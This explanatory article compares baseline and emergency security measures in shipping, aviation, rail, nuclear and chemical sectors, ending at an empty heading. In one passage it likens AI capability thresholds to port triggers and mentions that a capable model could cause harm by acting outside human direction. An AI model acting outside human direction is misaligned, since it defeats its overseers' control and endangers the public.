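# Two-tier security: baseline measures, emergency measures and the triggers between them

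## What is a two-tier security regime, and why not keep every measure on all the time?

Under a two-tier security regime, an organisation keeps one set of protective measures in force every day and holds a second, costlier set in reserve for when it has reason to expect trouble. Ports, airports, railways, power stations and military bases all work this way to some degree. In one week of May 2025, a port in southern India moved from its daily measures to its reserve measures and back.

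Adani Vizhinjam Port's *Increasing security levels from MARSEC Level-1 to MARSEC Level-2* (2025), a one-page circular to shipping agents dated 8 May, required every ship at berth, at anchor or on its way in to go to security level 2 at once and stay there until further orders. The levels come from the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code), which governments adopted in December 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each ship carries a security plan that lists the measures for each level, so crews did not have to work out for themselves what level 2 meant. The port also told crews to report suspicious activity and to exchange a "declaration of security" with the port, in which the two sides agree on who does what.

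The order came from India's Directorate General of Shipping, which had raised the level for all Indian ports, terminals and Indian-flagged ships. Daily Excelsior's *DG Shipping increases maritime security for Indian ports, terminals* cited an official who attributed the order to the conflict then under way between India and Pakistan. On 15 May the Directorate told everyone to return to their earlier levels. GAC (2025), a shipping services company that passed the advisory on to its customers, added that a port could stay at level 2 if its own threat assessment and its security committee's advice called for it.

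The case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. *Baseline measures* are in force at all times. The Port of Townsville's *Maritime Security Levels* page describes the Australian port's baseline measures as a fence between the berths and the land, and a gatehouse that opens only to people with a swipe card. *Activated measures*, or emergency measures, are extra measures that an organisation switches on for a limited time, such as more frequent patrols and closer screening of people and vehicles. The *trigger* is the condition or decision that switches them on, in this case the Directorate's order of 8 May. The *step-down* is the return to the baseline, which came a week later.

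"Two-tier" refers to the split between standing and activated measures, though the activated tier often has several steps. The ISPS Code, which the European Union (2004) wrote into its law, has two steps above the baseline. Level 1 is the minimum that ports and ships maintain at all times. Level 2 adds measures for a period of heightened risk, and level 3 adds more for a limited period when an incident is probable or imminent. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Maritime Security (MARSEC) Levels* (2025) describes level 3 as "resource intensive" and normally confined to very few ports at a time.

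### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Britain uses separate scales for the terrorist threat and for the security measures in force, which the Home Office described in UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006). The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence analysts, sets the *threat level*, a judgement of how likely an attack is, on a five-step scale from "low" to "critical". Security practitioners in government and in some infrastructure sectors set the *response level*, which describes the measures in force and has three steps: normal, heightened and exceptional. The threat level usually covers a broad area, such as a whole sector or the whole country, while the response level usually applies to a single site. The two roughly correspond, but the government warned that a change in the national threat level would not necessarily change the response level in any given sector.

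In July 2014, Norway's security police announced that the terror threat would come down. The next day the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which sets port security levels, lowered only the less exposed port facilities to level 1 and kept others at level 2, as The Local's *Norway continues to downgrade terror alert* (2014) reported. The news about the threat was the same for every facility, but the right response depended on how exposed each one was.

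Threat is only one part of risk. Norwegian ports assess risk as the relation between value, threat and vulnerability, according to Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office. If someone wrecks a quay so badly that ships cannot tie up, the port loses its business until the quay is repaired, and that business is the value at stake. The threat is who might want to wreck the quay and how likely they are to try. The vulnerability is how easily they would succeed against the port's current fences and guards. A new fence lowers the vulnerability but may not change a saboteur's intentions, and a lower threat estimate from an intelligence service is not evidence about how well the fence works.

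### The case for a reserve

The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen argued in *International Security* in 2007 that the central task of a terrorism alert system is to get people to take costly protective measures. A measure that costs almost nothing and bothers nobody belongs in the baseline, because there is little point in waiting for an alert to use it. Holding a measure in reserve makes sense only if it is worth the expense or disruption on some days and not on others.

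One drawback of keeping every measure on all the time is the financial cost. When the island of Jersey prepared to adopt the ISPS Code, its harbours committee estimated the cost of compliance in the States of Jersey's *Draft Community Provisions (Ship and Port Facility* (2004). Maintaining level 1, with the physical structures needed for higher levels, would cost £228,632 to set up and £373,945 a year to run. For level 2, the island would bring in extra guards and harbour staff on short contracts. The committee reassured legislators that the port would not need the highest levels at all times. Keeping the higher levels in reserve still cost money, because the island had to build the structures for them before any alert came.

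Even baseline measures can strain a port's finances. India's shipping secretary, Vijay Kumar, told a conference that ports' security spending ends up in their tariffs, and that shipping lines can take their business elsewhere. Internal government reviews had found ports where security staff outnumbered the port's own workers on the ground, according to Business Standard's *Shipping lines may move away if port tariffs too high*. In an industry association's survey of ports and other maritime bodies in August and September 2026, 68 percent of the 181 respondents named cost as an obstacle and 52 percent named staffing, according to PortNews' *IAPH urges IMO to update 22-year-old ship and port security code* (2026). The respondents have an interest in the answer, so the survey is better evidence of which pressures they feel than of whether the spending is excessive.

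Security measures also cause delays, which largely affect the port's users. Kumar pointed to a port near Mumbai that handles 20,000 containers a day, where a hold-up of a few minutes can cause severe congestion. It is hard to generalise about how much delay an activated tier causes. When Norway raised some ports to level 2 in 2022, the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Raised Maritime Security level in some port facilities* told ships to expect some operations to take longer while most activity went on as normal. Eight years earlier, the same step had closed the harbour at Geiranger, a tourist village on a fjord, to car ferries and cruise ships. The police had to inspect the dock, and the authorities evacuated and searched the village, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Fjordside tourist village evacuated*. A port could not function under such measures every day.

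Security measures also restrict people's freedom. The preamble to the ISPS Code states that nobody should apply the Code in a way that conflicts with fundamental rights, and it mentions sailors in particular. Crews live on their ships and need shore leave and access to medical care on land. A locked gate is tolerable for a week, but locking it permanently would confine people who are under no suspicion. Searches and identity checks raise the same problem for passengers and dock workers.

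Staff also cannot stay at full stretch indefinitely. The American armed forces use a graded series of "force protection conditions". The U.S. Air Force (2024) tells its bases that commanders must be able to sustain the condition called Bravo indefinitely, though even Bravo will probably affect missions if it lasts. The next condition up is Charlie, and U.S. Air Force's *FPCON Alert* (2009), a notice for display on a base, warns that keeping it in place for more than short periods may create hardships for units and their personnel. British officials draw a similar line. They describe the "heightened" response as additional and sustainable, and STFC's *What do threat levels and response levels mean?*, a staff notice from a public research body, adds the word "unsustainable" to the description of the "exceptional" response. Guards in their fourth week of double shifts probably do their jobs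 less well, so past some point a permanent emergency would lower security as well as cost more.

The last argument for holding measures in reserve is surprise. An attacker can watch a daily routine, time it and plan around it, and measures that appear without notice disrupt some of that planning. The U.S. Coast Guard lists increased unpredictability among its actions at level 2. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, guidance from a British police website, advises sites to keep the measures behind each response level out of public view, partly to disrupt reconnaissance. This is a weaker reason for a reserve than the others, because a port could get much of the same benefit by varying its baseline measures at random, without an alert.

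### The case against

All of this assumes that somebody will see the danger in time, but often the trigger is the attack itself. After a sea drone exploded, Romanian authorities put the port of Constanța at level 3 and stopped all people and vehicles from entering, as Mediafax reported in *Nivelul 3 de securitate, instituit în Portul Constanța după explozia unei drone*. In Boston, the Coast Guard officer in charge of the port raised it to level 2 on 15 April 2013, the day of the marathon bombing. Emergency measures also take time to put in place. Marine Link's *MARSEC Level Increased* (2013) records that ship and facility operators had 12 hours from the notice to confirm that their extra measures were in place. When an attack is the trigger, only the baseline measures are there to stop it, though the emergency measures may still stop a second one.

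The measures held in reserve can also be the wrong ones. After saboteurs damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, the Norwegian Coastal Administration raised the security level at 20 port facilities that serve the oil and gas industry. It did so because the facilities' risk analyses had barely considered sabotage, which made their ordinary plans inadequate. But the level 2 measures were based on the same analyses, and Riksrevisjonen found that they did not suit the new threat at several facilities. Four months passed before the Coastal Administration recommended that the facilities write new analyses and plans.

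I think this is the most instructive of the port cases, because it exposes a weakness that more vigilance would not have cured.

If a plan's writers didn't foresee a certain kind of attack, neither tier will cover it. Norwegian plans also age, since approvals last up to five years. Of the 79 facilities that renewed theirs in the first half of 2024, 62 percent did so in the final year of the approval period.

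Staff may also be out of practice with measures they seldom use. The ISPS Code therefore requires drills, but drills cause some of the disruption that keeping measures in reserve is meant to avoid. The port of Monrovia briefly suspended normal operations in April 2026 when it rehearsed the move from level 1 to level 2, with more screening, more patrols and closer watch on ships and cargo, according to The New Dawn's *Liberia* (2026).

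Finally, a patient attacker can wait for the emergency measures to end. The British government noted in 2006 that some attacks take years to plan. A group planning on that scale loses very little by waiting out a week at level 2, and it learns from a public step-down when the level has dropped. India and Norway both raised their levels until further notice, which gave attackers no end date to plan around but also meant that nothing in the orders forced anyone to end them. India also allowed individual ports to stay at level 2, which made the step-down harder for outsiders to interpret.

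These objections are strongest where attacks come without warning, and they support a strong baseline more than abolishing the reserve. ProtectUK's advice leans towards a strong baseline. It lists measures for sites to consider if the threat level rises to critical, and encourages them to adopt as many as possible to be prepared. The reserve then consists of measures that a site cannot afford, or cannot ask of people, for months on end.

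### Two kinds of trigger

The triggers so far have been changes outside the protected site. Riksrevisjonen lists every time since 2013 that the Norwegian Coastal Administration raised port security levels, and the list includes a different kind of trigger.

| Year | Where the level rose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One port facility | Discovery of a bomb-like object in the sea |
| 2014 | All port facilities | General rise in the terror threat |
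| 2022 | 20 facilities serving oil and gas | Nord Stream sabotage |
| 2023 | Facilities in the Oslofjord | Visit of an American aircraft carrier |
| 2024 | Facilities in the Oslofjord | Visit of an American aircraft carrier |

In the first three cases, the authorities had learned something about what an attacker might do. In 2023 and 2024, the stakes rose because of what was in the harbour, whether or not anyone had formed a new plan against Oslo. An attack that would have damaged a quay the week before could now hit a warship.

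An AI developer is in a comparable position when it trains a more capable model. Even if there are no more thieves and saboteurs than before, anyone who stole or misused the new model could do more harm with it, and so could the model itself if it acted outside human direction. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. These safeguards are capability-triggered, whereas the Indian ports' measures of May 2025 were threat-triggered.

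People often confuse the two kinds of trigger, partly because one event can set off both. A visiting aircraft carrier attracts attackers, and a more capable model is more worth stealing. The triggers differ in who is likely to notice them first. Intelligence services tend to get the first evidence of an outside threat, in fragments and sometimes too late. The owner of a dangerous asset is better placed to notice a change in the asset itself. A port's operators know when a carrier will visit and can have their measures ready. A developer can test a model before releasing it, though the tests may miss abilities that appear later.

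They also end differently. The port lowers its security level when the carrier leaves, and all the Norwegian episodes were short except the rise after Nord Stream. A model does not become less capable after a few quiet months. Safeguards triggered by a capability threshold have no obvious end date unless the developer withdraws the model or finds that the danger was smaller than it had believed, and in practice they become the baseline for that model. If the developer then learns of an actual attempt to steal the model, it would need additional measures to switch on.

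## How do aviation, shipping and rail divide standing from emergency measures?

In shipping, emergency measures are mostly prepared in advance, while American officials often write aviation's emergency measures when a threat appears. When India's ports went to level 2 in May 2025, for example, the order activated measures that were already in approved plans. An American airline that faces a new threat may instead receive newly written instructions. American railways have also received emergency orders written in response to a threat, but they have fewer measures to choose from because a railway station usually has no checkpoint to tighten.

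### Shipping: one plan, three levels

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote the ISPS Code in just over a year. The Code took effect on 1 July 2004, 18 months after governments adopted it, according to a draft of IMO's *Maritime Security Manual* (2011). Part A is binding and Part B is guidance, though the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) made some of the guidance compulsory in member states. The Code covers passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages, and the port facilities that serve them, which are the places where ship and shore meet, such as berths and anchorages. The European Union's *Directive 2005/65/EC* (2005) applied the Code's three security levels to ports, or parts of ports.

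Level 1 is the permanent minimum, level 2 covers heightened risk, and level 3 covers an incident that is probable or imminent, even if the target is unknown. Under the guidance, governments should set level 3 only on credible information and keep it only while the threat or incident lasts. They can go straight from level 1 to level 3.

British officials separate the threat level from the response level, but the Code uses one number for both. It defines a security level as the degree of risk that an incident will be attempted or occur, and that level also determines which measures apply. A government therefore cannot raise the level under the Code without also activating measures.

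The Code lists seven activities that every ship must carry out at level 1. The crew must perform all the ship's security duties, control access, control the boarding of people and their belongings, monitor restricted areas, watch the deck and the ship's surroundings, supervise cargo and stores, and keep security communications ready. The list for port facilities is nearly the same. Levels 2 and 3 keep the same seven activities and require extra measures for each, so a ship cannot meet level 2 merely by posting another guard at the gangway.

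The ship's or port facility's security plan sets out the extra measures. The government whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation acting for it, approves the ship's plan, and the government of the territory where the port facility is located approves the facility's. A private security organisation may review a ship's plan on the government's behalf, but not if it helped to write the plan. In the European Union, a ship's plan must let the ship move to level 2 "without delay" and, when necessary, to level 3.

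In access control, for example, each level builds on the one below it. At level 1, the guidance suggests that the crew check the identity of everyone who wants to board and confirm their reason from a ticket, work order or similar document. The ship and the port set aside areas for searching people, baggage and vehicles, and they keep people who have been checked apart from those who have not. Anyone who boards may be searched, and the plan specifies how often searches take place.

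At level 2, the crew can close some entrances, escort visitors and put extra people on deck patrol during quiet hours. They search people and vehicles more often and more thoroughly, and they may search part or all of the ship. With the port's help, they can close off part of the quay beside the ship and arrange boat patrols on the water side.

At level 3, the ship may keep only one controlled entrance and admit only people responding to the incident. Boarding and cargo work may stop, and the ship may have to evacuate or leave its berth.

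The guidance treats other activities in a similar way:

| Activity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted areas | Lock entrances; use cameras, guards or alarms | Watch cameras continuously; add guards | Close more areas near the incident; search them |
| Cargo | Routine checks of cargo, papers and seals | More frequent and detailed checks | Suspend loading; verify where dangerous goods are |
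| Ship's stores | Check deliveries against orders | Check before accepting deliveries; inspect more closely | Restrict, suspend or refuse deliveries |
| Unaccompanied baggage | Screen or search some or all of it | X-ray all of it | X-ray from at least two angles, or refuse it |

Most level 2 measures are more intensive versions of those at level 1, and a ship can keep trading while its crew carry them out. Many level 3 measures stop the ship from trading. The measures are mostly options in the guidance rather than requirements, so two ships at the same level may take different steps.

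Level 3 measures are also only partly written in advance. The plan lists steps the ship could take, but the crew should follow the instructions of whoever is responding to the incident. Port facilities must likewise follow any security instructions from their government. The master, or captain, remains responsible for the ship's safety and may ask the responders to clarify or change an order that could endanger it. The Code prepares the crew to take orders because no one can decide years in advance whether a particular ship should stay at its berth or leave.

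Two governments can set a ship's security level. The flag state sets it for ships that fly its flag, and the port state sets it for port facilities on its territory and for ships in port or about to enter. Both may hire private organisations for other security work, but under the Code they must set the level themselves.

If the port is at level 2 and the ship is at level 1, the ship must move up to level 2 before it enters. Its officers acknowledge the order, confirm to the port's security officer that they have begun the level 2 measures, and report any difficulties. A ship that cannot meet the port's level must notify the authorities before it enters or does any business with the port. Port officials can inspect, delay or detain a ship that does not comply. They may expel it or refuse it entry only if it poses an immediate threat that they cannot remove in another way.

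A ship can never be at a lower level than the port it visits, but it may arrive at a higher one, perhaps because its flag state has learned of a threat to ships flying its flag. The ship must then tell the port without delay, and the two security officers agree on suitable measures, which they may record in a declaration of security. The port does not automatically have to match the ship's level.

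### Aviation: directives, circulars and amendments

In American aviation, the baseline is a security program that each airline maintains and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) approves. It covers staff training, access to aircraft, and the screening of passengers, baggage and cargo. To amend a program in the ordinary way, TSA must give American airlines at least 30 days to comment and foreign airlines at least 45, which is too slow if somebody may be about to attack an aircraft.

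The federal regulation *Security Directives and Information Circulars* gives TSA two faster instruments. An Information Circular notifies airlines of a security concern but imposes no measures. TSA issues a Security Directive, which is binding, when it decides that a threat assessment, or a specific threat against civil aviation, calls for measures beyond those already in force.

Each directive sets its own deadline for compliance, since the regulation has no general one. Within the time the directive allows, the airline must acknowledge receipt orally and tell TSA how it has carried out the measures or how it will do so. An airline that cannot carry them out must propose an alternative, give its reasons and then implement whatever alternative TSA approves. Airlines may also send comments, and TSA may amend the directive in response, but a comment does not delay the directive's effective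 date.

Foreign airlines receive *emergency amendments* instead. *International Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, explains that TSA has direct authority over American airlines but not the same authority over foreign ones. But a foreign airline that flies to the United States must have a security program that TSA accepts, and TSA can add binding measures to that program through an emergency amendment. In many cases, TSA gives both groups of airlines the same or similar measures under different legal instruments.

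Mask rules during the COVID-19 pandemic followed this pattern. TSA used directives for airports and American aircraft operators and an emergency amendment for foreign carriers, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives and Emergency Amendment* (2021). A ship security plan written to stop weapons and intruders would probably have contained little of use against a virus. TSA could use its emergency powers against a different kind of danger because they did not depend on a prepared list of measures.

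Emergency amendments can also apply to American operators. TSA used one to speed up cybersecurity measures in aviation, according to the Transportation Security Oversight Board's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024). TSA asked the board, which reviews some of its emergency actions, whether a cybersecurity emergency existed that justified the faster procedure.

In June 2017, TSA announced a directive that was much more visible to passengers, after intelligence indicated that terrorists were trying to smuggle explosives in consumer items such as laptops. Among other measures, the directive required airlines flying directly to the United States from foreign airports to screen more closely any electronic device larger than a mobile phone. TSA had also used a directive against liquids in 2006.

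The discovery of a weakness at a foreign airport can also trigger a directive. TSA inspects foreign airports that serve the United States but cannot order them to make repairs, such as fixing a fence. It can instead order the airlines that fly from them to post guards around parked aircraft or screen passengers again at the gate. This trigger does not quite fit either of the two discussed earlier, a change in the threat or a change in what needs protection. The measures can end when the airport has fixed the weakness.

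American aviation also has some measures written in advance. When there is a specific and credible threat to a flight that is still on the ground, regulations require the airline to get the passengers off immediately and have the aircraft searched. If the aircraft is in the air, the airline must warn the pilot and have it inspected as soon as it lands. If the threat is to part of an airport, the airline must alert the airport operator and all the other airlines there. Bomb threats are similar enough for one procedure to cover most of them, but some new ways of hiding explosives need their own measures.

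GAO counted the directives and emergency amendments that applied to flights from foreign airports directly to the United States. It calls both "directives," and the term covers both in the figures below.

| Directives for flights from foreign airports to the United States | Number |
|---|---|
| In force in March 2019 | 46 |
| Of these, prompted by a threat | 28 |
| Of these, prompted by a weakness at a foreign airport | 18 |
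| Of these, limited to particular countries or regions | 33 |
| Of these, issued before 2014 | 25 |
| Cancelled or expired between fiscal year 2012 and March 2019 | 32 |

TSA policy requires every new directive to have a sunset date, on which the agency must cancel it or move its measures into the airlines' security programs. The policy also allows renewal, and TSA had renewed or updated the 46 directives an average of five times each. One emergency amendment from 2012 consolidated more than 20 earlier ones, and TSA had renewed it 13 times. Of the 32 cancellations, 12 did not end the measures, because TSA had moved them into a new directive.

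These directives stayed in force even though TSA reviewed them. TSA officials told GAO in an earlier audit that they considered every year whether to revoke or revise each one. For the 2019 report, GAO examined 43 reviews and found that TSA had generally followed its own procedure. However, TSA had no defined process for making a directive part of the baseline. GAO recommended that TSA create one with time frames, and the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, agreed.

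### The European rule and Annex 17

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008) sets minimum security requirements, called "common basic standards", for civil airports and for the airlines and other businesses that operate there. Each member state, airport and airline must have a security programme that explains how it will meet them.

Under Article 6, a member state may apply "more stringent measures" than the common standards. It must base them on a risk assessment, and they must be relevant, objective, non-discriminatory and proportional to the risk. The state does not need prior permission, but it must inform the European Commission as soon as possible after applying the measures, unless they concern a single flight on a specific date.

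Governments can use Article 6 in an emergency, but it doesn't require one. The measures must fit the risk, which allows them to stay in place for years if the threat lasts that long. Because Article 6 sets no end date, a government could also use it to keep its baseline permanently higher than its neighbours', with no deadline to reconsider.

American directives can affect European airports through the airlines that fly from them. Under Article 7, when any country outside the European Union requires different measures on flights from a member state, that state must notify the Commission, which may draw up a response. Otherwise, an airline could face two governments with different standards for adequate screening.

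Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, underlies both systems. The Annex requires states to keep the threat to civil aviation under review and adjust their security programmes accordingly. A 2025 chart by the International Air Transport Association (IATA) cites Standard 3.1.3 for threat assessment and Standard 3.1.5 for the duty to share relevant information with airlines and other operators so that they can assess their own risks.

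The same chart defines temporary measures as those an operator uses until additional measures become part of the local security system. Temporary measures in the IATA framework therefore lead to a stronger baseline, whereas a port that steps down from level 2 returns to the baseline it had before. TSA's sunset policy allows both outcomes, since officials can cancel a directive or make it permanent. Both options make sense because some threats pass, while others remain, such as a new way to build a bomb that people can keep using once they have learned it.

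### Rail and mass transit

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Two months later, the TSA issued security directives to American passenger railways. Operators had to inspect stations and trains frequently, use explosive-detection dogs where available, and remove certain rubbish bins from vulnerable platforms.

After suicide bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus in July 2005, the Department of Homeland Security raised its colour-coded alert level for mass transit alone and kept it there for about five weeks. Later in July, New York's police began random bag searches at subway entrances. Passengers could refuse, but then could not take their bags into the subway.

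These measures are modest compared with those at airports, largely because of how people enter. Airport passengers pass through a small number of checkpoints, and most arrive well before departure, so TSA can make every passenger take laptops out of bags by changing the procedure at those checkpoints. New York's subway had more than 450 stations and over four million riders on a working day, many of whom arrived moments before their train. The police could search only a small fraction of them. Searching everyone would have created queues on the pavement, delaying riders and giving an attacker another crowd to target.

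A railway can add patrols, dogs, random searches and announcements asking passengers to report unattended bags, but it has few options between these and closing a station. Restricting access to a single controlled entrance, a level 3 measure for ships, would amount to closing most of a busy metro station. Random searches may still deter some attackers, but an attacker who sees officers at one entrance can walk to another. Open systems therefore depend more on measures that work without a checkpoint, such as the design of platforms and carriages, and those belong mostly in the baseline.

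Rail companies have also disputed whether TSA's emergency powers suit a threat that does not go away. After a railway challenged TSA's cybersecurity directives in court, the two main American railway associations argued in ASLRRA and AAR's *Grand Trunk v TSA ASLRRA AAR amicus brief* (2024) that TSA should use emergency rulemaking narrowly, to respond to a discrete event for a limited period, and that it had not identified any such event. The associations have an interest in limiting the power, because their members bear the cost of complying, but they have a point. Hackers may probe a railway's systems every day for years, and if the threat is permanent, it is difficult to explain why the measures should escape the ordinary process of notice and comment. TSA's best answer is that a continuing threat can still suddenly get worse, and that waiting for a successful attack would defeat the purpose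 of emergency measures.

### Speed, fit, rehearsal and secrecy

Measures written in advance are faster to activate. The Code requires ships to respond to a higher level "without undue delay", and the operators in Boston had 12 hours to confirm that they had done so. A TSA directive can take weeks to develop even when it only extends existing measures to new places, and the 2017 directive on electronic devices took several months. Some of the difference comes from scale, since that directive applied worldwide. TSA officials also told GAO that they consult less when a threat is urgent. Shipping did its preparation earlier, in the 18 months between the Code's adoption and its entry into force and in the work on individual plans since then.

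Speed is of little use if the plan covers the wrong danger, as Norway found after the Nord Stream sabotage. A directive can name the country, type of cargo or device that concerns the intelligence services. In September 2017, after a terrorist plot in July that involved bomb parts sent by air from Turkey, TSA ordered airlines to submit advance information about cargo they carried from Turkey to the United States. A set of three general levels would not have produced such a narrow measure.

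But officials who write a measure in a hurry may not know how airlines will carry it out. TSA revised the 2017 rules on electronic devices twice within three months, partly to allow other methods of screening. By October 2018, the directive had reached its tenth version, judging by TSA's lettering system. An industry association and one airline told GAO that shippers could avoid directives aimed at cargo from particular airports by trucking the goods to another country first. All five foreign airlines that GAO interviewed said TSA generally did not ask for their views when it reviewed emergency amendments. GAO spoke to only ten airlines and did not claim they represented the industry, but the people who handle the cargo could have pointed out these problems. Most of the American airlines in the sample said coordination had improved since 2017.

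Shipping's emergency measures are easier to rehearse. A crew can practise closing entrances and searching the ship because the steps are already in the plan, and the European Union made the Code's guidance on the frequency of drills binding. Airline staff can practise the standing procedure for a bomb threat, but they cannot practise a directive that has not been written, so it is first tested when it is used for real. Two airlines told GAO that the rules on searching aircraft cabins were so vague that TSA's own representatives and inspectors interpreted them differently, and that inspectors had at times found the airlines in violation. A drill might have exposed the ambiguity earlier. Staff do become familiar with directives that stay in force for a long time, but by then those directives resemble baseline measures.

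The ISPS Code restricts who may read a ship's security plan, because the plan exists for years before anyone needs level 2 and an attacker who obtained a copy could study both tiers. Port officials can normally look at parts of a plan only if they have clear grounds to suspect a breach, have no other way to check, and get the consent of the flag state or the master. Even then, they cannot see the procedures for level 3 unless the governments concerned agree. These limits make it harder for a port to judge whether a visiting ship's emergency measures are adequate. The security level itself is less sensitive, and governments may announce it through ordinary notices to ships.

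An attacker cannot steal a directive before officials have written it. Once TSA issues one, airlines may share it only with people who need it for their work, unless TSA consents in writing to wider release. TSA sometimes withholds details even from the airlines that must comply, particularly airlines owned by certain foreign governments. Secrecy has practical limits, because passengers can see what happens at a checkpoint. Under the European regulation, the Commission generally publishes measures that directly affect passengers, while detailed procedures that contain sensitive security information stay classified.

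## How do nuclear, chemical, power and computer security handle raised threats?

An American nuclear plant declares its own emergencies, whereas ships and airlines usually wait for a government to tell them that the threat has risen. The staff on shift have 15 minutes to decide, by comparing what they can see with a list of thresholds that the plant drew up well in advance.

### Nuclear plants: thresholds that staff can observe

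The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has four emergency classes. Its *Emergency Classification* lists them in rising order as Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. A plant enters a class when it meets one of that class's *emergency action levels*. NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines these as predetermined, observable thresholds specific to the site. Federal regulations require every plant to have emergency action levels.

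The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, writes a model list, and each plant adapts it to its own instruments and layout. The NRC endorsed the latest edition, NEI (2024), in September 2025. The table shows two of the list's many kinds of threshold, one for radioactive gas and one for attackers.

| Class | Dose beyond the site from a gas release | Attack or threat of attack | What the declaration sets in motion |
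|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | None | Confirmed security threat | Operations staff stand ready |
| Alert | Over 10 millirem | Attackers on the owner's land, or an airborne threat within 30 minutes | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Over 100 millirem | Attackers inside the protected area | Response centres open; monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff take up their posts |
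| General Emergency | Over 1,000 millirem | No separate threshold | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

The dose thresholds are based on the dose at which the public would need protection. The Environmental Protection Agency's guides call for protective action, such as evacuation, at a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem. The General Emergency threshold is the bottom of that range, 1 rem (1,000 millirem), and the Alert threshold is one hundredth of that, 10 millirem. The plant therefore has two earlier emergency classes in which to position people and equipment before anyone outside the plant needs to move.

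Nobody can measure a projected dose directly, so NEI offers three ways to meet the Alert threshold. The first is a radiation monitor that stays above a set reading for 15 minutes. The second is a calculation, using the actual weather, that shows more than 10 millirem at or beyond a chosen point, usually the site boundary. The third is a field survey that finds either radiation above a set rate that the team expects to last an hour, or samples that imply a high enough thyroid dose.

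Suppose a monitor goes above its set reading at 10:00 and stays there. The shift manager should declare an Alert by 10:15, because the 15 minutes that the reading must last and the 15 minutes that staff have to declare an emergency run at the same time. Under an earlier NEI draft of the guidance, managers were to declare sooner if the reading was likely to last the full 15 minutes. After the declaration, the plant has 15 minutes to notify the state and county. It must also notify the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour of the declaration.

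If staff already have a dose estimate based on actual conditions, they should use it instead of the radiation monitor's preset threshold. Engineers calculated that threshold in advance by assuming a certain mix of radioactive material and certain weather. It is meant for the first few minutes, when the control room may have nothing better.

The plant's staff also decide when to step down. According to the NEI draft, they may move to a lower class once the condition that met the higher one no longer exists and the site's own requirements are met. They may also end the emergency outright. Because the written thresholds do not cover everything, the shift manager or emergency director may declare any class on judgement if events fit its general definition.

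NEI changed many of the thresholds in the 2024 edition, including one for an Alert that staff could not have assessed within the 15-minute limit. It depended on the radioactivity of a liquid sample, and collecting the sample in the field and sending it to a laboratory could take several hours. NEI removed this threshold, partly because others would catch any release that serious.

Another threshold was prone to false alarms because a radiation monitor inside the containment building can pick up radiation from pipes that are not leaking. NEI added the condition that staff must also see a sign of lost coolant, such as an unexplained fall in its level, before they conclude that the cooling system has failed. NEI also provided for earthquakes that occur while the seismic monitor is out of service. Staff can then declare an Unusual Event if people in the control room feel a tremor and somebody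 confirms that an earthquake occurred.

NEI also deleted some minor triggers. Under the previous edition, plants had to declare an Unusual Event if a tornado touched down inside the protected area, even if it damaged nothing, or if an automatic shutdown failed and operators promptly corrected it by another method. NEI argued that plants have ordinary procedures for such events and do not need to activate an emergency plan. As a trade association, NEI has an interest in fewer declarations, but the regulator accepted its argument. A tornado that cuts off the plant's outside power still triggers an Unusual Event under a different threshold.

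The regulator can still learn of an event that no longer triggers an emergency, because plants must report many things that are not emergencies. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites a plant that notified the NRC in 2024 after a secondary containment structure was out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. A low threshold for reporting lets the regulator learn from near misses, while the plant can keep a higher threshold for calling on its emergency staff.

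### Chemical plants: planning the increase in advance

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2007, relied on government warnings because a chemical plant's instruments cannot detect a saboteur's intentions. The standards required high-risk plants to plan their response before a warning came.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* lists 18 standards that chemical plants had to meet. Most covered baseline measures such as fences, access control and staff vetting. Standard 13 required a plant to step up its protective measures during periods of elevated threat. A general warning of attacks on the chemical industry would trigger this standard. Standard 14 required a plant to deal with specific threats, vulnerabilities or risks that the department had identified there. It would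 apply if, for example, intelligence showed that somebody had been photographing the plant's chlorine tanks.

A plant could choose its own measures, provided they met the level of performance required for its risk, and the law did not let the department insist on any particular one. One operator might plan to close all gates but one and search every vehicle, while another might bring in guards from a contractor and delay deliveries of its most dangerous chemicals. The plant had to put its measures in a site security plan, which the department reviewed, so an inspector could ask about the contractor's guards before anybody needed them. An archived government page, *Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, groups both threat standards with training and incident response, which fits because both concerned whether a plant could change what its staff did at short notice.

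This freedom suited large companies with security departments better than small ones. In 2014 Congress created a faster route to approval for plants in the two lower-risk tiers, and told DHS to publish a list of specific measures that would meet the standards. A small operator could copy measures from the list, but its plan would then fit the site somewhat less closely.

Congress allowed the programme's legal authority to expire on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, says in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS) Resources* that it can no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or require them to carry out their security plans. It encourages plants to keep their measures and offers voluntary help.

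When CFATS lapsed, chemical plants were no longer required to keep either their baseline measures or their measures for elevated threats, because both were in the same plan and rested on the same law. The government can still warn a plant of an attack, but it can no longer use CFATS to require the plant to act on the warning. Congress had set an end date for the whole chemical programme, whereas the TSA can set one for a single aviation directive and leave the airline's baseline in force if the directive expires.

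### Federal computer networks: two kinds of order

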